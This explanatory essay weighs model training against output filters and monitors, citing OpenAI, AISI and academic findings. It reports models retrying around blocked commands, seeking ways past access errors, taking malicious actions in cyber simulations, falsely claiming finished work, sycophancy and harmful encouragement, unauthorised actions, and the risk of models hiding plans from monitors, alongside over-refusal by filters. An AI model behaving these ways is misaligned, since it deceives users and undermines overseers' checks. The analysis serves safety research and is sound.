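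OpenAI tested Astra without the surrounding safeguards when measuring its resistance to jailbreaks, its obedience to restrictions, and its handling of disallowed content. It left protections on in its tests for users under 18, so those scores come closer to measuring the product.

The model's tendencies matter partly because a filter may depend on the model's cooperation. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a second model can block commands it judges unsafe. After such a block, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around it in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did.

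Training may also carry over to situations that nobody listed in advance, whereas a filter blocks only what it detects. OpenAI wrote the test of blocked commands after Astra had finished training. It also wrote a new test in which the model encounters a warning or an access error, and Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

The evidence from outside OpenAI is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. The institute doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected its behaviour.

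These results also suggest a good reply to the second position. A clearer rule cut the rate from 12% to 0.4% without changing the weights, so what a model tends to do depends partly on its surroundings. Testing a model without its usual instructions and safeguards measures its behaviour in one unusual setting, which may not be the most informative one.

### What the two detectors don't cover

Toxicity detectors and fact-checkers would miss some kinds of bad behaviour even if they caught every toxic or false statement. The answers in this table are invented.

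| Behaviour | Example | Toxicity detector | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "Spending your savings on a snow-globe shop is a brilliant plan." | Passes it | Passes it, since praise is an opinion |
| False report of work | "I ran all the tests and they passed." | Passes it | Catches it only with a record of what the model did |
| Harmful encouragement | "Skipping dinner again took real strength." | Probably passes it | Passes it |
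| Unauthorised action | "I've paid the invoice." (The user wanted a reminder.) | Passes it | Passes it, since the statement is true |

Assistants can often misreport their work when a task goes wrong. In tests for its GPT-5 report, OpenAI gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. The older o3 model gave a deceptive answer 47% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 17% of the time. A fact-checker that searches the web wouldn't catch these answers, because the evidence is in the record of the model's tool calls. A checker that reads this record might catch them, although even the best models in Qiu and colleagues' tests often misjudged such records.

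*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites Bloomberg, describes a case of harmful encouragement from GPT-4o. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it replied with lines celebrating hunger. A guard model with a self-harm category might have flagged the reply, but a detector that looks for rudeness would have found none.

Filters can also miss unauthorised actions because, as *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) observes, commercial guardrails mainly check text passing between the model and the user. The harm occurs when another system carries out an action the agent proposes. A checkpoint on tool calls can prevent this only if it can check each call against what the user has permitted.

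This is a strong argument against treating clean results from these two detectors as proof of alignment, but a weaker one against detectors in general. Developers can build a detector for flattery or for actions beyond a user's instructions, as long as somebody has thought of the behaviour first.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update failed because of this behaviour, which nobody had tested for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account.

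The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease.

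The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints, including from former technology executives and AI experts, that ChatGPT was endorsing even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, including user feedback and "internal signals" that it doesn't describe. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended.

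OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI made the lasting repair in GPT-5 by using a sycophancy score as a training reward, and it measured large falls in sycophancy in live use. It noted that instructions are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than retraining does.

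If OpenAI had built a filter for flattery, it might have had to rewrite a large share of ordinary answers, because excessive praise could turn up in a reply about almost anything. But a change to the model caused the problem, so the episode doesn't show that changing the model is safer than filtering its output.

### Harm done by filters

A third position is that filters and the scores behind them can do harm. Hartmann and colleagues argue this in their 2026 review of Perspective API, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Perspective's false alarms silence some of the people it is meant to protect. Developers who used it both to filter training data and to grade models also built its mistakes into the standard for judging those models, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that it then stopped working as a measure.

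GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward was similarly a crude score that became a target, although it measured approval instead of toxicity. The launch also shows that good scores can be falsely reassuring when no test covers the behaviour that got worse.

But removing filters wouldn't end wrongful silencing. Ramnauth and colleagues describe needless refusals as a persistent failure of trained models too. An operator can also lower a filter's sensitivity much faster than retrain a model. Weak filtering harms minorities as well, as it did when Grok published antisemitic posts.

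Hartmann and colleagues want to improve detection rather than abandon it. They point out that Europe's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act impose duties that depend on someone being able to measure harmful content. They want detectors that take account of who is speaking to whom, show when people disagree about a label, and stay independent of the systems they evaluate. Such detectors would answer much of the third position, but Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that met even their two basic requirements of reproducibility and a clearly stated target.

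### Detectors as a guide to retraining

A fourth view is that a detector is most useful for showing developers what to fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. While monitoring that use, OpenAI found unwanted actions that its tests hadn't covered. It paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model became worse at retaining its instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to retain them better.

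OpenAI says that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, and that it saw no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It had also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. Because OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together and published no failure rates from before or after, its account can't show how much the retraining contributed.

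Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. This risk probably depends on what the monitor reads. An answer that no longer reads as flattering has mostly stopped being flattering, so the model could hide little flattery from the sycophancy score. But a model can leave a plan out of its private reasoning and still carry it out.

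Developers can use a monitor to discover a problem, then train and test against that problem without using the monitor, but the monitor may still become less effective. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, yet Astra's ability to control what appears in its reasoning still increased.

A monitor also can't alert developers to a problem it wasn't built to detect. With GPT-4o, developers learned of such a problem largely from public complaints.

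### What measurement could settle

One large experiment would settle much of the factual disagreement. A developer would test an old and a new model, each with its filters on and off, and have people label the results without knowing which set-up produced them. Some tests would cover behaviour that neither the trainers nor the filters' designers had prepared for.

If the old model with filters did as well as the new model without them, even on the unfamiliar tests, the case for putting the model first would be much weaker. If the filters helped only with familiar harms, that would support the coverage argument. To test the third position, the developer could count the harmless answers lost in each set-up, separately for different dialects and groups. To test the fourth, the developer could retrain the model on a monitor's findings, then compare how far the monitor's flags fell with how far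 the failures found by people fell. A much larger fall in flags would suggest that the model had learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's Astra report contains only part of this comparison. For example, it says that safeguards around the model would "plausibly" stop many of the attempts to get past the warnings and access errors in one test, but it gives no results with those safeguards on.
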